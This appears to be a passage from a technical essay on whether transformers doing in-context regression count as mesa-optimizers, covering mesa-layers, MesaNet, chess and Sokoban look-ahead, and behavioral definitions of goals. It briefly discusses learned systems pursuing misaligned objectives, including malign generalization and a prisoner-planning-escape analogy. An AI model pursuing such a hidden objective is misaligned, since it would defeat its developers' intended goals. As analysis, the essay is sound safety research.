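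A follow-up essay in 2024 tried to define search in a way that covered random trial and error, gradient descent and binary search, but called the resulting definition too broad to be of any use for finding search in a neural network. It also found no clear line between selection and control, since even a thermostat could count as searching over the options "up" and "down". The essay suggested looking instead for smaller operations, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and modifying options. An attention layer modifies an implied slope, and a stack of layers evaluates that slope in a limited way, but neither compares slopes.

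*Clarifying mesa-optimization* applies the 2019 definition to transformers and finds that it may be too broad. One could argue that an attention layer searches because it scans many inputs and reweights them, and that a form of linear regression searches according to an objective. The post concedes that this "might technically fulfill the criterion" but calls it an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

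The worked example shows this. Suppose the options are the tokens in the input. The layer gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) scores of 3 and 6, but it uses both pairs instead of picking the one with the higher score. The scores also measure how similar the inputs are, not how well a slope fits, so this would not be a search for a low in-context loss. And if scoring tokens counted as search, all transformers would be searching even before training, since every attention layer scores tokens.

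According to the post, large models probably rely on a messier stack of heuristics with some features of search, as a grandmaster does with one second to choose a move. The post describes transformers as very unlikely to run procedures of variable length, such as tree search, and predicts that even models trained on optimization problems will not apply the same step repeatedly. The small regression networks are an exception to that prediction, since their layers do repeat nearly the same step. But they are consistent with the claim about variable length, because a five-layer network takes five steps whether the pairs are easy or hard to fit.

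### Networks that consider future moves

Some game-playing networks come closer to comparing options. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move in one forward pass, without the engine's usual tree search. On difficult puzzles, they replaced the network's activations for one square with activations from a slightly altered position. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land, on average large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify that square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of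 chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined puzzles with two almost equally good lines and found that disrupting a later move in one line often made the network favor the other. However, Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also reports that learned priors can override the look-ahead.

The evidence is more detailed for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read a network's planned routes from its activations. They also changed the activations to make the network take a longer route than usual. Changes to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of attempts for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes. Taufeeque,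 Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how such a network chooses between routes. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared in the activations at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two, both routes stayed active. The network also drops routes that run into obstacles by passing negative activations back along them.

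Unlike the regression networks, the Sokoban network therefore holds several options at the same time, gives them different strengths and keeps one. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and distinguish it from in-context regression, which in their view "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". The 2019 definition doesn't require agentic behavior, but it does require a search, and the Sokoban network has the stronger case for meeting that requirement. Its objective is less clear. The researchers compare the strength of a route's activations to a value function, an estimate of how much reward an action will lead to. Yet these activations don't reflect the length of a route, even though the network received a small penalty for every move in training. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because they connect a box to its target sooner.

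## Layers with a built-in solver and networks whose objective can be switched

The number-pair networks learned their update rule in training, but no part of them explicitly represents the loss that the rule reduces. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed an attention layer with an explicit loss and a built-in method for minimizing it, so training did not have to discover either. Being learned and being explicit are therefore separate properties, and a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense needs both.

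### The mesa-layer

The mesa-layer computes keys, values and queries from the tokens, as any attention layer does. It then finds the matrix Φ that best maps the keys so far to their values, and applies this matrix to the current query. At every position it solves

minimize ½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

where the sum runs over all positions up to the current one. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which grows stronger as λ gets smaller. The solution is

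Φ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

Linear attention computes only the first factor. The second factor corrects for how large the keys are and how much they overlap. When the penalty is very strong, this correction is almost the same in all directions, so the mesa-layer behaves like linear attention multiplied by a constant.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query is 3. With λ = 1, the slope is 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67, and the prediction is 5. With λ = 100, the prediction is 5.99. One layer of linear attention predicted 3.

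Inverting a matrix from scratch at every position would be slow. The layer instead uses the Sherman-Morrison formula, which updates the previous inverse when a new key arrives. If R is the second factor, the update is

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − Rₜ₋₁kₜkₜᵀRₜ₋₁ / (1 + kₜᵀRₜ₋₁kₜ)

and R starts at λI. In the example with λ = 1, R starts at 1. The first key lowers it to 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the second lowers it to 0.5 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is the value used above. The layer has a clearly stated objective but, like exact least squares, only a weak claim to be searching.

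Von Oswald and colleagues tested the layer on their next-item prediction tasks. When the tokens already contained inputs and targets, one mesa-layer predicted much better than one linear attention layer, and even six linear attention layers did not quite match it. With ordinary tokens, the best network had two attention layers: a softmax layer that can pair inputs with targets and a mesa-layer that fits them. It outperformed seven-layer softmax transformers.

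The researchers took this as further support for their theory. If ordinary transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves the problem at once should do at least as well. The result fits that prediction but is weak evidence about ordinary transformers, because least squares is a very good method for these tasks, and a layer that performs it exactly would do well regardless of what ordinary transformers compute.

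### MesaNet and later layers

The original mesa-layer was impractical for language. It had to process positions one after another, which made training about ten times slower at 400 million parameters. It also could not be trained with forget gates, which reduce the weight of older tokens. Training without them raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 23%.

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) solved both problems with a version of the layer that handles many positions in parallel and uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations by successive approximation. They trained language models with up to a billion parameters and compared them with models that differed only in this layer. The largest MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 on six text collections. The best earlier recurrent layer, which also compresses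 the past into a state of fixed size, reached 13.87, so the gain was small, and it required extra computation. MesaNet roughly matched an ordinary transformer on perplexity, but scored only 41.8% on tests of recalling information from the input, against the transformer's 52.3%.

Unlike a fixed stack of attention layers, MesaNet can also vary how much computation it uses. The models normally ran 30 solver steps, but predicted just as well with about nine on average when the solver stopped once its answer was accurate enough.

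Even so, MesaNet never computes its loss. All it keeps from the past is the two sums in the formula for Φ, which are 10 and 5 in the example. Values of 0 and 5 instead of 2 and 4 would give the same sums, and so the same best slope without a penalty, 2. That slope fits the original pairs perfectly, but its squared-error loss, ½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖², is 2.5 on the new ones. The sums therefore determine the best slope but not how well it fits. The designers stated the objective in their derivation, but the running layer contains only the resulting formula, much like the regression program with a typed-in gradient.

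Other designers treat the loss as a replaceable part. *It's All Connected* (2025) describes a layer by four choices: the form of its memory, the loss, the rule for retaining old information, and the optimization method. Linear attention, the mesa-layer and several other designs fit this scheme. *ATLAS* (2025) also uses it, and specifies that only the memory changes during the inner optimization. Choosing the loss when building such a layer does not give the finished network a way to change it.

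A stated objective may also matter less than it seems. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied layers that take gradient steps on a built-in loss while they process the input. They reversed these steps, so that the layers increased the loss, and retrained the networks from scratch. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. The language model's built-in loss measured the correlation between predictions and values, so reversing the steps had the same effect as reversing the sign of the values, and training could compensate by reversing the sign of the weights that produce them.

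Liu and colleagues also gave trained networks extra gradient steps. The built-in loss fell, but the networks' predictions got worse. This is weaker evidence, since the other weights had adapted to the original number of steps. The same caution applies to MesaNet, whose predictions got worse with fewer solver steps. The experiment with reversed steps avoids this problem because the researchers retrained the networks. It shows that a network can do well with a layer that works against its stated objective.

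### What training contributes to a mesa-layer

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of design "hard-coded optimization", their term for architectures in which the learned part "provides only the objective function and not the optimization algorithm". They suggested that such architectures might make mesa-optimizers less likely, because a network with a built-in optimizer has less need to learn one. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues likewise write that training discovers the layer's objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves".

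This is true only if "objective" means the particular regression problem. The designers fixed squared error as the loss. Training determines the weights that produce the keys and values, and so determines what the layer predicts from what. In the example, the keys are the inputs and the values are the targets, and the slope is close to 2. If training had swapped them, the same solver would predict inputs from targets and find a slope close to 0.5. If it had set all the values to zero, the slope would be zero and the layer would do nothing. Training also sets the strength of the penalty and how quickly old tokens lose influence.

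The attention heads in MesaNet appear to use this freedom. In almost every layer, the equations for one or two heads became harder to solve as the text grew longer, while those for the other heads stayed easy. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the objectives differ widely across heads and layers.

A mesa-layer is therefore designed to be an optimizer, and its objective is partly learned. Despite its name, it does not make a network a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, because the base optimizer did not find the optimization algorithm.

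### Chan's question about switching losses

Nostalgebraist had objected that the attention layers cannot be made to optimize a different loss. Chan replied by asking whether it would be enough for a transformer circuit to switch between gradient descent on L1, L2 and L∞ losses depending on the prompt, or if no prompt could make it switch but changing a parameter inside the network would. Chan also asked how much of a circuit one could change before it became a new circuit instead of the old one with a new target.

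The L2 loss adds up squared errors, the L1 loss adds up absolute errors, and the L∞ loss is the largest absolute error. They can give quite different answers. For the pairs (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 8), the best slope is 4 under L2 (the average of the targets), 2 under L1 (the median), and 5 under L∞ (halfway between the extremes).

Gradient descent on any of these losses changes the slope by a weighted sum of the inputs. With the slope at zero, the prediction errors are 2, 2 and 8, and L2 uses them as the weights. L1 uses only their signs, so the weights are 1, 1 and 1. L∞ uses only the sign of the largest error, so the weights are 0, 0 and 1.

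A linear attention layer cannot compute the signs. It only multiplies and adds the numbers in its tokens, so its output is a polynomial in those numbers. The sign function is constant on each side of zero and jumps at zero, which no polynomial does. Adding more linear layers only raises the polynomial's degree.

An ordinary transformer also has nonlinear parts, which can come very close. Many of them use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a prediction error e, the expression

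ReLU(10e + 1) − ReLU(10e − 1) − 1

is exactly 1 if e is above 0.1 and exactly −1 if it is below −0.1. Between these values it is a straight line. Strictly speaking, a network that used this expression would be descending a Huber loss, which treats small errors like L2 and large ones like L1. The L∞ case requires the network to compare errors, and softmax can do this approximately by giving nearly all the weight to the highest score.

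Designers of layers with an L1 loss face the same problem. *It's All Connected* replaces the sign with a smooth curve because the jump could make training unstable. It also proposes layers that use the error itself below a threshold and only its sign or direction above it. With a fixed threshold, this Huber loss is a single objective that treats small and large errors differently, not a switch between L2 and L1. The objective changes only if the threshold does, and the paper allows the threshold to vary with the context.

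Chan's circuit would qualify under the reading of "explicitly represented" that requires a separate component to set the objective, as long as the three updates use the same layers. The updates differ only in how they turn prediction errors into weights. If one signal controlled that conversion and the same layers did everything else, changing the signal would redirect the whole procedure. Whether the signal came from the prompt or an internal parameter would matter little, since the network would represent it during the forward pass either way.

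The answer is different if the network contains three complete circuits and the prompt only selects one. Each circuit would be as inflexible as the original attention layers, and the signal would label a circuit rather than specify an objective. Even with shared machinery, the network would accept only three losses, while nostalgebraist's program accepts any function. Chan suspected that there might be no clear cutoff, which seems right for the number of losses. The last part of the question has a fairly clear answer for the original linear layers, however, because making them descend an L1 loss would require adding a nonlinear part, which is closer to building a new circuit than to redirecting the old one.

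### Selection, programs and logistic regression

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent on many convex losses. Their attention layers use ReLU instead of softmax. Several heads together approximate the derivative of the loss, so the loss is fixed in the weights of those heads. Squared error needs only a few heads. For the logistic loss, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of heads required. (Their list of methods also includes Lasso, which puts an L1 penalty on the model's weights but still measures prediction errors by their squares.)

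Bai and colleagues also constructed transformers that choose between learning algorithms without an instruction in the prompt. In one construction, the network calculates a summary of the examples to decide whether the task is regression or classification. In another, it fits several models to some of the examples, such as ridge regressions with different penalties, and selects one that does well on the rest. The second construction comes closer to the 2019 definition than the plain attention stack does, because it scores several options and chooses among them by score. However, Bai and colleagues set its weights by hand.

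They also trained transformers on tasks with two different noise levels. Noisier data require a stronger penalty. A single network came close to the best possible predictions at both levels, and with 20 examples it did better than ridge regression with any one penalty. This shows that training can produce the behavior, but not that the network contains a switch, because the best predictor for such a mixture is one fixed formula that averages the two ridge solutions according to how likely each noise level is.

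In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) went much further by supplying the algorithm in the input. Their transformer has at most 13 layers, and its output becomes its next input. The input contains data, working space and a list of instructions. Each instruction applies a function to stored numbers and can jump to another line of the program if a certain number is zero or negative. The designers fixed the list of available functions in the weights.

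With these instructions, the transformer can run gradient descent on a small neural network, including backpropagation. A user could change the loss by changing the program, as long as the list contained the necessary functions. The jumps would also let a program try a smaller step whenever the loss rose. Of the constructions, this one is closest to a program that accepts an arbitrary objective. But the objective and the search procedure come from whoever writes the input, and the designers set the weights by hand. Giannou and colleagues warn that their design method has nothing in common with how real language models are trained.

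*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* has the strongest training result of the three works, but its objective cannot be switched. The loss is, strictly, the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ))

where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. The gradient is an average of the vectors −yᵢxᵢ, each multiplied by its exponential term. Dividing the gradient by the loss turns these terms into weights that add up to one, and they are exactly the weights that softmax produces from the scores −yᵢ(w·xᵢ). One softmax head can therefore take this rescaled step exactly, whereas the construction by Bai and colleagues needs many heads to approximate a plain one.

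To produce these weights, softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, which is N times the loss. For the pairs (1, −1) and (2, 1), the sum is 2 at a slope of zero, and the loss is 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the layer moves the slope to 0.1. In the next layer, the sum is about 1.924 and the loss is 0.962. So unlike the linear layers, this layer calculates its loss, up to the constant factor N, and meets the strictest reading of "explicitly represented". It also stores the current weights in a token. But it uses the loss only to scale the step, not to compare slopes.

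Training can produce this layer. The paper proves that a single layer trained to imitate one step of plain gradient descent learns the rescaled step instead. This training changes only two numbers in the weight matrices, which control the step size and the scale of the inputs. Neither can turn the exponential loss into a different one. The exponential comes from the softmax function, and the researchers chose the loss behind the step that the layer had to imitate. They then obtained a deeper network by applying the trained layer repeatedly.

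The table compares these systems with the original linear attention layers.

| System | Where the objective comes from | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention trained on number pairs | Fixed in the form of the update | The update rule |
| Mesa-layer and MesaNet | Designers fixed squared error | Keys, values and penalty, but not the solver |
| Gradient descent with ReLU attention | Fixed in the weights of the heads | Nothing in the hand-built version |
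| Selection among algorithms | The examples select from a fixed list | Similar behavior, by an unknown mechanism |
| Programmable looped transformer | The program in the input | Nothing |
| Softmax layer for logistic regression | Fixed by softmax and the training target | One layer, which researchers then repeated |

### A test for a separable objective

An experiment on a trained network could show whether it has an objective that is separate from its update rule. Suppose a network has learned to use L1 or L2 depending on a signal in the prompt. Researchers would look for activations that carry this signal and copy them from an L1 run into an L2 run, without changing the L2 run's pairs. If the objective is separate and those pairs are (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 8), the prediction for an input of 1 should move from 4 towards 2. The two runs should use different pairs, because otherwise the copied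 activations might contain the L1 answer.

This alone would not rule out two complete circuits with a selector. Researchers could also disable the layers that seem to carry out the updates. If both losses rely on those layers, descent on both should suffer. Researchers could also copy in the other loss's signal halfway through the network. If the machinery is shared, the later layers should continue from the slope reached so far and move it towards the new target. Finally, they could set the signal to a value between the two used in training. If the network then descended a mixture of L1 and L2, the signal would look much more like a representation of the objective than like a label.

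A natural first test would be to switch the strength of the penalty in the transformers that Bai and colleagues trained on two noise levels. In the mesa-layer's version of the problem, raising the penalty 1/λ from almost zero to 1 lowers the prediction for the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from 6 to 5. If copying activations from a noisy sequence into clean ones consistently caused the corresponding change in predictions, the network would have at least one adjustable part of an objective that training had produced.

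## Definitions based on behavior and the intentional stance

On a behavioral definition, a network has an objective if assuming that objective helps us predict what the network does, even if nothing inside the network represents it. Some systems that fail the explicit-objective criterion would therefore qualify, possibly including the number-pair networks. But when the inputs are much larger than in training, we can predict these networks' answers far better from their update rule than from the goal of a low in-context loss.

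### The behavioral objective

Hubinger and colleagues make the idea of a behavioral objective more precise with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a system's behavior and infers a reward that would explain it. The system's behavioral objective is whatever a perfect version of this method would recover. By contrast, only a system that optimizes internally has a mesa-objective.

In a mesa-optimizer, the behavioral objective and the mesa-objective should be closely related, because the mesa-objective determines the behavior. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar situations, since it computes its behavior from that objective. For example, a model whose mesa-objective is to reach green arrows would go to an arrow that someone had moved away from the exit.

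For a single attention layer, the inverse method gives an odd answer. Suppose an observer sees that the layer's predictions for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) imply a slope of 1, and assumes that this slope is the best one by the layer's own standard. The standard cannot be squared error, which is lowest at a slope of 2. One that fits is

−(1/N) Σ yᵢwxᵢ + w²/(2η)

This is the negative correlation between predictions and targets plus a penalty on steep slopes. With a learning rate of 0.2, it equals 2.5w² − 5w for these pairs and is lowest at w = 1, the slope the layer produces. The same match holds for any other two pairs. The formula has more content than the bottle cap's made-up objective, but it only restates the update rule, because solving for the lowest point gives back the layer's weighted sum of known answers.

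An observer of a deep stack would more naturally explain its behavior as minimizing squared error, because ten layers come very close to the least-squares prediction.

### Humans and the case for a broader definition

The 2019 definition may exclude humans, although Hubinger and colleagues use them as a model case of mesa-optimization, with evolution as the base optimizer. Matthew Barnett argued that humans clearly don't meet the definition, because most human optimization is implicit. He said a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have already done most of the optimization. He also saw little reason to think the brain compares those alternatives against an explicit objective. He took "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the objective, and predicted that extracting a coherent one from a brain would be very difficult.

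Barnett's other example was a small network that learns to collect keys in a maze. It moves towards a key if it sees one and otherwise follows the wall. It only applies this heuristic, though an outsider might think that it plans routes and values keys. Such a network could still competently pursue the wrong thing, which worries safety researchers. Barnett therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", for cases where a trained system does something so bad in deployment that complete failure would have been better.

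Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, strongly agreed. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense. He described the risk as an AI system's capabilities carrying over to new situations while its objective does not, and he defined that objective through the intentional stance. He argued that the choice of definition has practical consequences, because researchers who expect an explicit mesa-objective may try to find it in a network's weights and check it. That approach would fail on a dangerous system that has no such objective.

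Critics of Barnett's argument replied that humans do sometimes optimize explicitly, for instance when planning how to get out of debt. One of them imagined a prisoner who spends an hour a day planning an escape and otherwise lives like any other inmate. He threatens the prison's security almost as much as a prisoner who thinks of nothing else. By this reasoning, explicit optimization matters even if it explains only a small part of what a system does.

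Richard Ngo asked whether humans were a central example of the 2019 paper's definition, and whether mesa-optimizers would represent their objectives as explicitly as humans do. One of the paper's authors replied that humans are "fairly weird" because evolution selected them for an objective that developers are unlikely to choose for AI. The author expected AI systems to represent objectives much as humans do if progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power, and more explicitly if it came from new designs with specialized parts. This reply doesn't settle whether humans meet the definition. In the discussion of Barnett's argument, one of the paper's authors was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and thought the claim worth keeping was that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion used to select it.

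These are good reasons to worry about more than explicit search, but they don't put the number-pair networks in the category Shah had in mind. He was concerned with systems that stay capable in new situations, and the simplest of these networks can no longer fit the data at all when the inputs grow.

### Hubinger's defense of a mechanistic definition

In his 2021 AXRP interview, Hubinger named the intentional stance as an alternative and said there wasn't necessarily anything wrong with it. He objected that it makes it hard to say when training will produce an optimizer. Behavior in training doesn't show which kind of model has emerged, so the answer depends on the inductive biases of training, which are its tendencies to favor some internal mechanisms, such as simpler ones, over others. Hubinger argued that search is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes well, so training might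 favor it. The intentional stance asks only whether a model is well described as an optimizer, which doesn't specify a mechanism whose simplicity we could judge.

Research on linear attention supports his point about method. Ahn and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues could prove under what conditions training leads to a step of gradient descent because they could write down the weights that implement it. It is hard to see how a proof could start from the condition that a network is well described as having a goal. But their proofs are about a particular update rule and would be just as useful if nobody called the result an optimizer, so they show that a mechanistic description is useful but not that the 2019 definition is the right one.

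### Dennett's intentional stance

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system "as if it were a rational agent" and predicts that it will do whatever serves its goals, given its beliefs. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behavior from its physical makeup. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, stating the goal gives a much shorter description. The paper mentions the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, which plays well even without search and for which "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a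 list of its weights.

On this approach, the evidence that a system has a goal is that assuming the goal gives good predictions for little effort. If we know nothing about the weights of a ten-layer stack, we can suppose that it wants to be accurate and believes what the pairs show. We would then predict an answer of 6, which is almost exactly right. The same reasoning predicts 6 for a single layer, but the layer's answer is 3. Assuming a goal also saves little effort for the single layer, since its complete formula fits on one line.

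Barnett observed that treating something as an optimizer is often the best approach when we don't know how it works, but that we can use better models once we can look inside it. Researchers already have such a model for small linear networks.

Some work on formalizing the intentional stance avoids the question of which systems really are agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recommends studying even thermostats as if they were agents, whether or not they lack some important property. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that we can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways, and doubts that we can tell agents from non-agents in principle. On this view, we may describe an attention layer as wanting a low loss, but we may also ascribe a different goal to it, or none.

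### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by what a whole physical system does over time. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system doesn't need a goal, or even a separate part that does the optimizing. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree both qualify. A bottle cap does not, because water already in the bottle stays there, and a drop outside has no tendency to return.

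One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program still reaches the right answer. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash. Flint's account therefore suggests disturbing a network halfway through its calculation to see whether it recovers.

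The regression program with a typed-in gradient passes this test on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). After its first step the slope is 1. If we overwrite this with 5, the next two steps move the slope to 3.5 and then 2.75, and it continues towards 2.

The hand-built attention stack has no stored slope to overwrite, and its later layers don't correct a change to the running prediction. Suppose we instead change the target entries of the two pairs after the first layer to −3 and −6, the errors that a slope of 5 would leave. The later layers then subtract 9 from the prediction for an input of 3, so it approaches −6 instead of the correct 6. The stack reaches the right answer only if we also change the prediction from 3 to 15 to match the new slope. The pairs' errors shrink towards zero whether or not we change the prediction, so part of the network behaves like an optimizing system, but the network's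 output does not.

The typed-in program and the stack represent their objective equally explicitly, but they differ in how they respond to a disturbance. The program keeps the original data and can compare any slope with them. The stack overwrites the targets, so after a disturbance it has nothing to compare its prediction with. A single layer has no later steps in which to recover, and Flint's essay likewise excludes a feed-forward network that identifies faces from its definition.

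### Formal tests of agency

Orseau and colleagues compare the stances by calculation. They treat a "device" as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" as something that usually takes the best action for some goal. An observer starts by giving each description a probability of one half, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule while watching the system.

The calculation was tested on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. It gave a very high probability that the object was a device when it ran in circles or turned at every wall, and that it was an agent when it went straight to a balloon. The object also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because simple reactions were even less likely to bring it to such an awkward spot than an agent was to take such a long route.

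The result for an attention layer would depend on which devices and goals we allow. If the devices include the layer's formula and the only goal is a low squared error, every answer from a single layer adds evidence that it is a device. The formula predicts each answer exactly, while under the goal the shortfall from 6 to 3 can only be a mistake. If we also allow the penalized correlation above as a goal, both descriptions predict every answer, and the layer is a borderline case, like the thermostat.

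*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) objects that this kind of test considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might pass for an agent. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat fails too, because it would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For the same reason, the paper generally counts the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

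This suggests that the training of an attention layer is an agent and the trained layer is not. If developers switched the training loss from squared to absolute error, training would produce different weights, but an already trained layer would behave as before. In-context learning makes this harder to judge, because the pairs in the input can reflect a change in the world. If they follow a tripling rule, as (1, 3) and (2, 6) do, the slope after one layer is 1.5 instead of 1. One could count this as adaptation, with the pairs as the layer's past experience, or as the normal operation of a fixed policy that takes the pairs as input. On both readings, the layer can respond to new facts about the targets but not to a new standard of success, because its input cannot specify one.

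In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They score a system by how much better we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. So that imperfect agents also count, they consider every level of competence and use the one that predicts best. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. It scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it always goes towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random.

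A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure treats reliable failure and reliable success as equally unlikely to be accidents. Suppose we record only whether an attention layer lowers or raises the in-context loss on each task. With the same weights, the layer scores 0.69 on tasks where it always lowers the loss, and also on tasks with inputs so large that it always raises the loss. On an even mixture of the two, it scores 0, because no single level of competence predicts its behavior better than chance.

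MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on which situations they measure it in and which outcomes they consider. For example, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the highest possible score if its goal may refer to its own actions. They suggest that reverse engineering a network could help with both problems, although they considered behavioral methods more practical at the time.

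Newer work often combines behavioral approaches with analysis of internals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) relies on the intentional stance but also considers a policy's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's environment in controlled ways and probes its internal representations.

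### The same rule on larger inputs

We can compare the two descriptions by giving the layer data that it wasn't tuned for. Suppose the layer keeps its learning rate of 0.2, which works well for (1, 2) and (2, 4), but receives the pairs (3, 6) and (6, 12). The targets are still twice the inputs, so the best slope is still 2.

The layer moves the slope from 0 to 0.1 × (6×3 + 12×6) = 9. The errors grow from 6 and 12 to −21 and −42, and the loss rises from 45 to 551.25. We can predict the slope of 9 exactly from the update rule, but a system that we could predict from its goal would have taken a shorter step. Any learning rate below about 0.089 would have lowered the loss, and one of about 0.044 would have reached the best slope in one step.

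The layer doesn't fail on all unusual data. The table compares four sets of pairs.

| Pairs | Best slope | Slope after one layer | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| (1, 6), (2, 12) | 6 | 3 | 45 | 11.25 |
| (2, 4), (4, 8) | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| (3, 6), (6, 12) | 2 | 9 | 45 | 551.25 |

The second and fourth sets have the same targets and the same initial loss, but the layer does well on one and very badly on the other. The goal of a low loss gives us no reason to expect this difference, but the rule explains it. Tripling only the targets triples both the best slope and the layer's slope, so the layer still gets halfway to the best slope. Tripling both the inputs and the targets makes the step nine times as long but leaves the best slope at 2.

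The scaled-input experiment showed the same weakness in trained layers. Von Oswald and colleagues also scaled the hidden function, which changes the targets but not the inputs, and again the layer did as well as gradient descent. Their deeper networks likewise followed GD++ outside the training range.

Adding layers makes the failure worse. On the rescaled pairs, each layer of the hand-built stack moves the slope to the other side of 2 and makes it 3.5 times as far away, so after ten layers the slope is about −552,000. The typed-in regression program diverges in the same way from any starting slope except exactly 2. On these data it therefore has no basin of attraction and is not an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

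The example cannot show that the layer fails the 2019 definition, because that definition requires a system only to look for options that score well, not to find them. A programmer who sets the learning rate too high has still run gradient descent. The example does count against Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that a mesa-optimizer will keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar situations, at least if the mesa-objective is squared error.

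The reply also weakens the case for inferring a goal from behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates an agent's reward from its planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behavior. It proves that any behavior is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. One has a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior directly. Another reverses both the planner and the reward of the correct pair, and is about as simple as that pair.

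We could say that the layer seeks a low loss and always moves 0.2 times the gradient downhill, or that it seeks a high loss but always moves the wrong way by the same amount. Both descriptions predict a slope of 9. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between such descriptions requires assumptions that we can't get from observation alone. We can find the fixed step by looking at the layer's weights, but once we know the step, we can predict the slope without mentioning a goal.

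For a single layer, the update rule is the better description even within the training range, where predicting from the goal gives the right direction but a value of 6 instead of 3. For a deep stack within that range, the goal is almost as accurate a basis for prediction as the rule and is easier to use, especially for someone who cannot inspect the weights. On much larger inputs, the goal is no longer useful for predicting either network's output, while the rule still gives the exact answer.

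## How the meaning of "mesa-optimization" shifted

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) required a mesa-optimizer to search using an explicitly represented objective. By 2023, researchers also used the term for small attention networks whose objective they described as implicit. This broadened the meaning, but less than it may seem, because the 2019 paper supports much of the newer usage and AI safety researchers already disagreed in 2020 about what the term covered.

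### Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. In meta-optimization, developers train a system to do optimization, such as tuning the gradient descent that trains another system. Mesa-optimization occurs when a model trained on some other task learns to optimize internally because this helps with the task. For example, a network trained to play chess might learn to search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues set meta-optimization aside, although it also produces a kind of learned optimizer. The distinction matters for safety because one of their two main concerns is unintended optimization, and developers who set out to train an optimizer know they are training one.

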